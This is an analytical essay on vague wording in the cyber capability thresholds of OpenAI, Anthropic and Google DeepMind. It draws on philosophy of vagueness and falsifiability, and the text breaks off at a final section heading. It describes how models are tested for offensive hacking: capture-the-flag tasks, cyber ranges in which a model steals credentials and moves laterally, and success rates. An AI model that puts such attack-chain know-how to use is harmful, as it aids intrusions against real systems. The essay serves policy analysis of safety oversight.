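# Vague wording in the cyber capability thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

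## What cyber capability thresholds are and what follows when one is crossed

A cyber capability threshold is a written description of a level of hacking ability in an AI model. Once a model fits the description, its developer has to put stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set these thresholds in published policies, which the industry calls frameworks. The companies define the thresholds mostly in ordinary words rather than test scores, so someone has to judge whether a set of results fits the description.

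People who agree on every test result can still disagree on that judgment. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's framework has a threshold named High, which a model reaches if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports results on three sets of tests. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to clear the marks OpenAI had set on all three. The model scored 90% on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications and completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks.

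The definition doesn't specify how hardened a "reasonably hardened" target must be, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether these results show that the model reached High. The model carried out attacks from start to finish with no human help. But the simulated networks mostly lacked the monitoring and defences that might have stopped an intruder, and the model failed in a scenario that locked it out for setting off too many alarms. It also solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of High but could not rule it out, and would apply the High safeguards as a precaution.

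### Frameworks and the if-then rule

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea of a framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from May 2024.

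The companies were planning for models they did not yet have. OpenAI recalls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, well before its models came near dangerous levels, it wanted a guide for spotting progress and planning its response. As late as April 2025, it judged in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its best models could not yet cause severe harm through hacking or biology, with or without safeguards. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

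The frameworks set if-then rules: if a model can do X, the developer will not release it (or, at higher levels, go on building it) until safeguards Y are in place. This avoids imposing heavy safeguards, which cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, on models too weak to do much damage. It also means the developer plans its response before it has a dangerous model ready to sell.

OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in several steps. It runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand which suggests that the model may have the capability in question. The results go into a Capabilities Report. A group of senior staff reads the report and judges whether the model meets the threshold's verbal description, weighing the scores together with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. The group may clear a model solely because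 it scores below the indicative thresholds, but scoring above them is not enough to show that it has crossed the capability threshold. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called excellent results on all three sets of tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

Others in the industry share OpenAI's difficulty. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, acknowledges that cyber thresholds can be hard both to set and to evaluate.

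### The terms that the definitions and tests rely on

An exploit is code, or a sequence of inputs, that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner never intended, such as run an attacker's commands. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists and even an owner who installs every update is exposed. A zero-day exploit is an exploit that uses such a flaw. A hardened target is a system set up to resist attack, for example one with every patch installed, few ways in from outside and somebody watching the logs. The three companies' frameworks contain no exact standard for what counts as hardened.

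Two kinds of test are common. In a capture-the-flag task, the model gets a self-contained puzzle, such as a program with a security flaw, and solves it by retrieving a hidden string of text called the flag. These tasks isolate particular skills, and someone has planted the solution in advance. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to string many steps together. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, it must break into a web application, steal valid login credentials and then change the access rules so that it can move on to other machines. This is closer to a real intrusion, although a range has fewer things to distract an attacker from the right path than a network that people have worked in for years.

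A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget that testers allow. OpenAI counts a range scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. Requiring success in most trials could lower the score even if the model were unchanged. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, let OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt on its ranges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found performance still rising at that limit. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do in the real world.

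A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag set in April 2026 with a score of 96%, and OpenAI did not run the set on the more powerful Pro setting of the same model. A saturated test still shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how far the model exceeds that level, which a developer needs to know to judge whether it has reached the next threshold.

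### What a verdict sets in motion

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that High covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical covers those that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at High. At Critical, it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and the framework's table requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate standards.

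These rules affect customers. After OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, monitored conversations for signs of attack and routed some risky traffic to a less capable model. Customers who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of both the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at Critical. The company also planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first.

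Even when a model's rating is clear, people can disagree about what it requires. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that a High rating in cyber does not by itself require those safeguards, but acknowledged that the framework's wording is "ambiguous". The wording gives some support to both readings, since the framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for large-scale internal use of a model rated High, but the risk it describes alongside them arises "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods. The dispute matters legally because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and forbids them to mislead the public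 about whether they comply with it.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and has one for cyber. *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches this level. A safety case is an argument, open to assessment by others, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework also recommends "Security Level 2+" to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. This level takes a baseline from the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Google may accept a different level if it judges the existing security to be adequate.

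Google sets an alert threshold below the CCL to warn that a model may soon reach it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyber but not reached the CCL, according to the Google model card that ConductAtlas reproduces. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. The plan may include moving the alert threshold if Google finds the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant. If Google finds that a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels, it treats the risk as acceptable for further development and release.

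Anthropic's system is harder to compare with the other two. The table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyber. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written with SB 53 in mind, which sorts capabilities into tiers. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

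### Who decides

All three companies make the decision internally. At OpenAI, the senior staff who read the Capabilities Report form the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive names) makes the final decision and may do so without waiting for the group's advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

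Google DeepMind is less specific. Its framework leaves "the appropriate governance function" to accept risk before a release, and its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no body or office. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin, which seems fair because an outsider who wanted to contest a decision could not tell from it who had made the decision.

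At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that depend on it. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the person who applies the wording helps decide what it means. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

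Outsiders can apply the same labels, but their ratings don't require a developer to act. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.5 was High and rated Anthropic's Mythos as Critical on OpenAI's scale, but Anthropic has no duty to act on a rating under a competitor's framework.

### Three kinds of verdict

A developer can announce that a model has reached a threshold, that it has not, or that the developer cannot rule out that it has. OpenAI has made all three kinds of announcement about cyber capabilities.

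When a developer says a model has reached a threshold, it is claiming that the model has the capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company said this of Astra and the Critical threshold on September 1, 2026, and released the model two days later. A developer may also say that a model has not reached a threshold, which is a claim that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* describes that model as very capable in cybersecurity but short of High. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below Critical partly because the model failed to produce a working exploit of critical severity in any of the widely used, hardened programs the company tested it on.

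"Cannot rule out" describes the developer's evidence, not what the model can do. OpenAI used the phrase for GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold in February 2026, and again for Astra and the Critical threshold on August 7, about three weeks before it settled on "reached".

The statement that a model has "not reached" a threshold is much easier to refute than the statement that the developer "cannot rule out" that it has. A single clear success at the feat in the definition would count against "not reached", provided people agree that the target was hardened and that nobody helped the model. "Cannot rule out" is true as long as reasonable doubt remains, so a critic would have to show that the evidence at the time already excluded the capability. Later proof that the model has the capability would not show that the developer was wrong when it made the statement.

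OpenAI has acted on its "cannot rule out" verdicts to its own disadvantage, so it would be unfair to call them evasions. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex the cyber safeguards it associates with High. When it announced its doubt about Astra, a day after reaching that conclusion, it was already pausing internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security rules. In public, OpenAI has been less careful to distinguish "cannot rule out" from a finding that a model has reached High. On the day it said it lacked definitive evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). "Cannot rule out" is also not among the findings OpenAI lists for its Safety Advisory Group, which may find a threshold crossed, find it not crossed, or ask for deeper research. The nearest provision is a promise to start work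 on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal determination.

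## How loose wording can protect a verdict from test results

A vaguely worded threshold leaves some cases open, so a developer can accept every test result a critic produces and still keep its verdict in good faith. Philosophers have worked out rules for when a vague claim is true, false or neither, and those rules help identify the test results that could prove a developer wrong.

### Borderline cases

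A word is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him more carefully won't settle whether he is tall, since nobody doubts his height. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry notes that such cases lead people to "competing verdicts".

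Some cases look borderline only because people lack the means to settle them. A boy may seem borderline obese until his mother works out his body mass index. In other cases the question itself is incomplete, and no investigation could answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these absolute borderline cases.

A test can leave a verdict unsettled because it has too few attempts or because the definition is vague. Suppose a model breaks into a target in 9 of 20 attempts, and the question is whether it succeeds at least half the time. It might, because a model with a true success rate of exactly half would still score 9 or fewer about 41% of the time. A few hundred more attempts would make the answer much clearer. But suppose the true rate is known to be 45%, and the question is whether the model "can" break into the target. More attempts will not help if the definition doesn't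 specify how often a model has to succeed.

Developers' public statements tend to assume that more testing would help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that their new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show the models had crossed a threshold. More testing can settle the question only if what is missing is evidence. If the threshold is vaguely defined, a developer could keep testing indefinitely and still be unable to rule out that its model had crossed it.

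### Admissible readings

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" and illustrates it with an invented definition, in which a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. Someone could complete it by drawing the line at any of several places without contradicting it.

Philosophers call such a completion an admissible precisification. Here it is called an admissible reading, meaning a way of making a vague definition exact that is consistent with its wording. Under supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true on every admissible reading and false if it is false on every one. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, adds that a statement has no truth value if it is true on some readings and false on others. So "14 is nice" is neither true nor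 false, while "20 is nice" is true wherever one draws the line.

A test result contradicts a verdict only if it makes the verdict false on every admissible reading of the threshold. If the verdict is still true on even one admissible reading, the developer can reply that it meant that reading, and a critic who knows only the wording and the result cannot refute the reply.

However, a verdict that survives in this way deserves little credit. If a model meets the threshold on one reading of the wording but not on another, neither "reached" nor "not reached" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who learns that a case is borderline ought to become less confident. To be accurate, a company would have to announce that the model falls in the range the wording leaves open, and none of the usual verdicts means that. "Cannot rule out" comes closest, but it suggests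 a lack of evidence.

Supervaluationism has rivals. Epistemicists hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so there is some exact day on which a person stops being a child. Subvaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on at least one reading, which makes borderline statements both true and false. The choice between these theories matters a lot for logic but less for a critic of a borderline verdict, who cannot show that the verdict is simply false under either rival theory. It may be false on the epistemicist view, but nobody can know that it is, and on the subvaluationist view it is true as well as false.

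The harder problem is deciding which readings are admissible, and that is often vague too. Reading "many" as "at least one" is clearly inadmissible. Reading it as "at least two" is doubtful, and people can reasonably differ over whether it is doubtful enough to exclude. Varzi calls the question of which readings are admissible notoriously difficult, both in practice and in principle. So the range of results consistent with a verdict has no sharp boundary, although some results clearly fall outside it.

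### What a verdict rules out

As a young man in Vienna, the philosopher of science Karl Popper noticed a similar problem in how followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler used evidence. They could explain any behaviour. If a man pushed a child into the water to drown it, they could say he felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime. If a man gave his life trying to save the child, they could say he felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend. If astronomers had looked during an eclipse and found no bending, the theory would have been refuted.

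Popper (1957), in *Science*, concluded that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that a theory is better the more it forbids. He called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail. He also thought that testability comes in degrees, which is useful here because few cyber verdicts are completely immune to evidence. Each extra reading that the wording allows gives a verdict another way to be true, so it can only shrink the set of results that the verdict forbids.

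Popper criticized people who reinterpret a theory after the evidence has gone against it. He argued that real support comes only from tests that could have failed, so "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry). Some supervaluationists, however, think it can be sensible to leave a meaning unfinished and fill it in later, as new information and interests arise, and judges often seem to do this with vague laws. The timing matters a great deal for a cyber threshold, because a developer that decides what "many" means after running the tests can choose the reading that suits the result, whereas one that decides beforehand risks a result it may not like.

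If no test result could contradict a verdict, outsiders can't learn from the verdict how the model did in the tests. This is true whether or not the frameworks count as science. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, rejects Popper's standard as a way of telling the two apart. Popper himself accepted that one conflicting observation is rarely enough to refute a theory in practice, since the observation may be mistaken. He compared the scientists who accept an observation to a jury, which follows agreed rules but can still get the facts wrong.

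### Where the room comes from

Words of degree are the most familiar source of vagueness. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) complain in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many of the industry's cyber thresholds depend on "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably" without clear definitions. Microsoft's framework refers to "meaningful uplift" for an attacker and Amazon's to "material uplift". Uplift is the improvement a model gives over other tools. If a trial finds that attackers work 30% faster with a model, two readers can accept the finding and still disagree about whether 30% is meaningful.

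Words of degree leave only limited room for interpretation, though, because people hardly disagree about cases at either end of the scale. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example in which the cut-off for "tall" varies around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. In that example, a man of 185 cm counts as tall about 84% of the time, and a man of 195 cm more than 99% of the time.

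The claim that a model "can" do something is indefinite unless it specifies a success rate or a number of attempts, and often a cost as well. Researchers use "can" in incompatible ways. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) defines accuracy as a model's chance of success in one attempt, and capability as whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and an 87% chance in 200.

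*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The choice of standard can change a score dramatically. In an invented case in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves nine of them at least once but none all four times, so it scores 90% if one success is enough and zero if it has to succeed every time. Both standards appear in published research, so it would be hard to dismiss either as a misuse of the word "can". The conference paper *Position* (2025) warns more generally that conclusions become unreliable when evaluators don't state how test performance relates to capability.

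The baseline for a comparison may also be missing. Jackson and colleagues worry that developers who compare each new model with earlier AI systems, instead of with people working without AI, will come to accept dangerous abilities as normal. Suppose that "significant" means at least 50% better than the baseline and each new model makes attackers 20% more productive than the last. No model gives significant uplift over its predecessor, yet after four models attackers are more than twice as productive as they were at the start.

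When a threshold doesn't define its target class, a developer can also choose which results count. A developer that calls a network "hardened" only if defenders are monitoring it can disregard a model's successful attack on a fully patched but unmonitored server, however often the model repeats it. Jackson and colleagues found a similar gap in how the attacker is defined, since a threshold about attacks on hardened targets may not specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

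Finally, some thresholds refer to outcomes that no test of a model can measure. Google DeepMind's threshold, in the version of its framework that Jackson and colleagues quote, depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Severe" is a matter of degree, but "expected harm" has a fairly exact meaning, which is the damage from each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A test can't measure this harm because it observes only the model, and the harm also depends on criminals, victims and defenders.

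### Ten targets and eight readings

An invented example shows how quickly the room for interpretation adds up. Suppose a model reaches a threshold if it can break into many hardened targets without human intervention, a simplified version of wording in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Testers choose ten targets that everyone accepts as hardened and give the model 20 attempts at each.

Without help, the model breaks into target A 12 times, target B 9 times, target C 3 times and target D once. It breaks into target E 5 times, but only after a human gives it one hint. It never breaks into the other five targets.

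Nobody disputes these numbers, but the threshold's wording can be read in different ways. "Many" could mean at least three targets or at least five. "Can" could mean succeeding once in 20 attempts or in at least half of them. "Without human intervention" could rule out a hint, or allow one as long as the model carries out the attack itself. Together, these choices give eight possible readings of the threshold.

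| "Many" | "Can" | One hint | Targets that count | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | Once | Barred | 4 | Reached |
| At least 5 | Once | Barred | 4 | Not reached |
| At least 3 | Once | Allowed | 5 | Reached |
| At least 5 | Once | Allowed | 5 | Reached |
| At least 3 | Half the attempts | Barred | 1 | Not reached |
| At least 5 | Half the attempts | Barred | 1 | Not reached |
| At least 3 | Half the attempts | Allowed | 1 | Not reached |
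| At least 5 | Half the attempts | Allowed | 1 | Not reached |

The model reaches the threshold on three of the eight readings and falls short on the other five. A developer could therefore announce either verdict and cite readings that support it, without contradicting the test results.

The count of five readings to three depends on which readings are on the list, so it doesn't show that the model is three-eighths of the way to the threshold or that "not reached" is the better verdict. If people also disagree about "hardened", and a stricter sense of the word excludes targets A and B, there are sixteen readings and the model reaches the threshold on four. Adding readings changes the proportion, but only removing them can settle an open case. A critic who wants to overturn the verdict therefore has to argue about the wording rather than the test results, for example by showing that "half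 the attempts" makes no sense as a standard because a serious attacker needs only one success in 20 attempts. That argument has some force, but so does the reply a developer might give, that failed attempts set off alarms and get an attacker locked out.

The test results would settle the case without such an argument only if the model met the strictest reading or failed the loosest. If it broke into five targets, each unaided and in at least 10 of 20 attempts, it would reach the threshold on all eight readings, and "not reached" would be false. If it broke into fewer than three targets, even counting single successes and successes with hints, it would miss the threshold on all eight, and "reached" would be false. The other six readings need no separate check because they all fall between these two in difficulty.

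Many results lie between the extremes. A hypothetical model might succeed in only 3 of 200 unaided attempts, once on each of three targets. Its developer could still announce "reached" by counting three targets as "many" and one success per target as enough. Another model, also unaided, might break into four of ten targets every time and each of the other six in 9 of 20 attempts. It would succeed in 134 of 200 attempts and have a better than 80% chance of breaking into any target within three tries. Its developer could still announce "not reached" by requiring success in at least half the attempts on at least five targets, since only four meet that standard.

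A critic can compare models to show that two verdicts can't both be right, even when the test results contradict neither one separately. Fine noticed that vague statements can be logically related even when each is unsettled by itself. People may call a blob on the border between pink and red either colour, but nobody can truthfully call it both. Fine called this penumbral connection. Suppose a new model breaks into every target at least as often as the old model did, with no more help. On any reading that puts the old model over the threshold, the new one is over it too. A developer that announced "reached" for the old model and "not reached" for the new one would therefore be wrong on all eight readings. To defend both verdicts, it would have to change its reading between the two models or produce evidence from outside the tests.

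### A clause about expected harm

For a threshold that depends on outcomes, agreeing on the words is only a start. Suppose that people agree to measure a model's expected harm over a year by multiplying three numbers: how many attacks of a certain kind criminals attempt, how much the model raises each attack's chance of success, and how much damage a successful attack does. With 1,000 attempts, a rise of 0.001 and damage of $1 billion, the extra harm is

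1,000 × 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 billion a year.

Nobody knows the number of attempts or the damage very well. If the figure for each could be ten times too high or too low, the estimate ranges from $10 million (100 × 0.001 × $100 million) to $100 billion (10,000 × 0.001 × $10 billion), a ten-thousandfold difference. Testing the model can narrow only the middle factor, 0.001, so even a perfect test would leave that whole range in place.

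The middle factor is also hard to measure. A rise of one in a thousand is too small to show up in 20 attempts. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that a success rate is below one in a thousand.

Experts do disagree on the scale of a tenfold error in either direction. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how these factors would change in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly difficult test tasks. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities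 moved further apart as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a sum of money has no upper limit.

The same researchers put the questions to language models playing the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. When all the factors were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the rise in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Only nine experts took part, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The disagreement matters here because it was widest on the factors that a model test does not measure.

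Their results also show that the three-number formula is too simple, since AI may change how many people attack and what they attack, as well as how often they succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year without the model, each with a 0.001 chance of success, and the model doubles that chance to 0.002. The extra harm is $1 billion, as before. If the model also leads criminals to double the number of attempts, total harm rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, so the extra harm is $3 billion. A test that measured only the change in the success rate would miss two-thirds of that extra harm, even if the measurement were perfect.

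### How far a result has to go

If the framework draws its line at $5 billion of extra harm a year, a test result could still contradict a verdict under the three-number formula, but only if it were extreme. A model that raised the chance of success by more than 0.5 would be over the line even on the lowest guesses about attempts and damage, and one that raised it by less than 0.00005 would be under the line even on the highest. Any result in between is compatible with either verdict, and the top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom. For the ability to break into many targets, the range is much narrower, and a model's result could plausibly fall above or below it.

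The developer can also deny that the targets were hardened, and sometimes it will be right. But "hardened" has clear cases as well as borderline ones, and a reading that excludes the clear cases is inadmissible. Suppose the ten targets are widely used systems, fully patched and closely watched, which the developer picked because they were hard to attack. If the model breaks into nearly all of them at almost every attempt, without help, it has reached the threshold on every admissible reading.

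## The wording of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, clause by clause

OpenAI's actual thresholds leave more room for interpretation than the invented one about ten hardened targets, because they contain more undefined terms and a model can meet them in more than one way. Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which depends on expected harm. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold.

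### OpenAI's High threshold

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, rates a model's cyber capability as High if the model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It gives two ways a model could do this: automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The framework does not define "existing bottlenecks", "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant".

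A bottleneck is anything that limits how many attacks people can carry out, such as a shortage of skilled hackers, and most criminal operations have several. If a model writes exploits so well that a gang no longer needs an expert, but the gang still needs people to negotiate ransoms and launder money, the model has removed only one of three bottlenecks. The clause leaves unclear whether that is enough to meet the threshold. It also gives no date for "existing". If attackers already use last year's models to write exploits, a shortage of exploit writers may no longer count as an existing bottleneck when OpenAI tests this year's model.

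"Reasonably hardened" presumably sets a lower standard than "hardened" in the Critical threshold, so critics can hold OpenAI to some consistency. If OpenAI accepts a target as hardened when judging one model against Critical, it can't deny that the same target is reasonably hardened when judging another against High. "Operationally relevant" seems to exclude flaws that are useless to a real attacker, such as a bug in a program that nobody runs, but it doesn't specify how useful a flaw must be.

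The "or" between the two routes makes High easier to reach. The second route requires neither a hardened target nor a complete attack, so a model that always gets caught halfway through a company's network could still qualify by finding and exploiting software flaws. When OpenAI announces that a model has not reached High, it is therefore claiming that the model can't meet either condition, and a critic can refute this by showing that it meets one.

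The word "including" may widen the threshold further. OpenAI introduces the two routes with "including by", which suggests that they are examples and that a model could remove bottlenecks in another way, though the grammar also allows them to be a complete list. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and objects that it requires automation, although AI might give people a massive boost before it automates anything. The objection holds if the list is complete. If the routes are only examples, a model that let one hacker do the work of fifty could reach the High threshold without automating a whole attack.

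### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model can also reach Critical in two ways. The first is to use tools to develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", "without human intervention". The second is to come up with "novel strategies" for attacking "hardened targets" and carry them out "end-to-end", when a person has supplied only "a high level desired goal". OpenAI does not define any of these terms.

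Security teams commonly grade flaws as low, medium, high or critical. "All severity levels" probably means that the exploits must go all the way up to the most severe kind. OpenAI seems to read it this way, since it placed GPT-5.5 below Critical partly because that model produced no exploit of critical severity. A literal reading would exclude a model that exploited fifty critical flaws and no minor ones, which can't be the intention. It is also unclear whether the phrase applies to each system separately or to all of them together, and so whether a model that exploits minor flaws in nine systems and a critical flaw in a tenth would meet the condition.

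"Critical systems" could mean systems that society depends on, such as power grid controls, or software that runs almost everywhere, such as web browsers. OpenAI's description of the associated risk supports both meanings, since it mentions military and industrial systems as well as exploits for "all software".

"Without human intervention" can't exclude every human contribution, because somebody has to start the model and point it at a target. The definition also allows tools, which people build. One common tool feeds random inputs to a program until it crashes, which often exposes a flaw. If engineers spend a month adapting such a tool to one operating system and the model then uses it to find a flaw, readers could disagree about whether the engineers' work counts as human intervention.

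The second half of the definition is mostly looser. It doesn't require "many" targets, "critical systems" or any particular severity, and it lets a person set the goal. It also doesn't require the targets to be "real-world", so a well-defended simulated network might count. But the model has to carry out the attack, whereas under the first half it only has to produce a working exploit, and its strategy has to be "novel".

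The difficulty of the second half depends mostly on what "novel" means. In describing the risk, OpenAI gives two examples of what novel cyber operations may involve: novel zero-days and novel methods of command-and-control (how attackers direct machines they have taken over). If one new zero-day is enough to make a strategy novel, a model that used one to break into two hardened targets would reach Critical, and the first half's demands for "many" systems and "all severity levels" would hardly matter. If a strategy is novel only when no attacker has tried anything like it, very few human hackers would meet the standard. OpenAI offers its examples to explain the danger, not to define "novel", so the text allows both readings. The same commentary that described High as vague described Critical as "extremely high", which is fair only on the strict reading.

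The two halves are joined by "or", so "not reached" is false if a model meets the strictest reading of either one. "Reached" is false only if the model fails the loosest reading of both.

OpenAI has revised these levels before. It called its first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a living document. In version 2 it removed the levels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its practical work, and wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. OpenAI was rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, still measures Astra against the existing framework's Critical threshold. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that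 threshold.

### How paraphrases change the thresholds

None of the three developers' definitions contains the phrase "zero-day discovery at scale", though people often use phrases like it to sum up such thresholds. The first half of OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model both to discover flaws and to turn them into working exploits. "At scale" also leaves out the threshold's conditions on severity, the kind of system and human help.

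News reports change the definitions in similar ways. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, "with little or no human guidance". This version drops "many" and "all severity levels", replaces developing exploits with finding flaws, and allows a little human help. A model that found unknown flaws in two secure systems but couldn't exploit them would fit this description without meeting either half of OpenAI's definition.

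The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* summarizes OpenAI's High threshold with "well-protected" in place of "reasonably hardened", which makes it sound harder to reach. The summary also lowers the threshold, because its second route to High only requires a model to detect vulnerabilities automatically, while OpenAI's requires the model to exploit them too. Readers can check the summary against the full clause, which The Decoder prints below it, but a critic who works from a paraphrase may accuse a developer of breaking a rule that the developer didn't write.

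### The same words in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI has a second document with cyber thresholds, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. At Tier 1, a model gives help equivalent to public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 is close to High, and Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI calls the tiers "measurable thresholds", but the cyber tiers contain no numbers.

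Tier 2 requires the model to give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", while the High threshold doesn't specify which attackers benefit. A model that was useful only to a large state agency could therefore be High without reaching Tier 2. OpenAI also lists examples beside each tier, and those for Tier 2 include technical novelty, campaigns that are either long and stealthy or short and aggressive, and "consistency in operations". Consistency is the closest that either document's cyber definitions come to requiring reliability, but OpenAI attaches no success rate to it.

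OpenAI's two documents word the top cyber threshold in practically the same way but set very different levels of harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe economic damage starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred. A model that met the definition might well be able to cause losses above both amounts, but readers can't tell from the wording how much harm OpenAI has in mind.

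In the legal framework, OpenAI also writes that, out of caution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It describes this as past practice and does not promise to do it every time. The Preparedness Framework's list of possible findings omits this case.

### Google DeepMind's move from costs to harm

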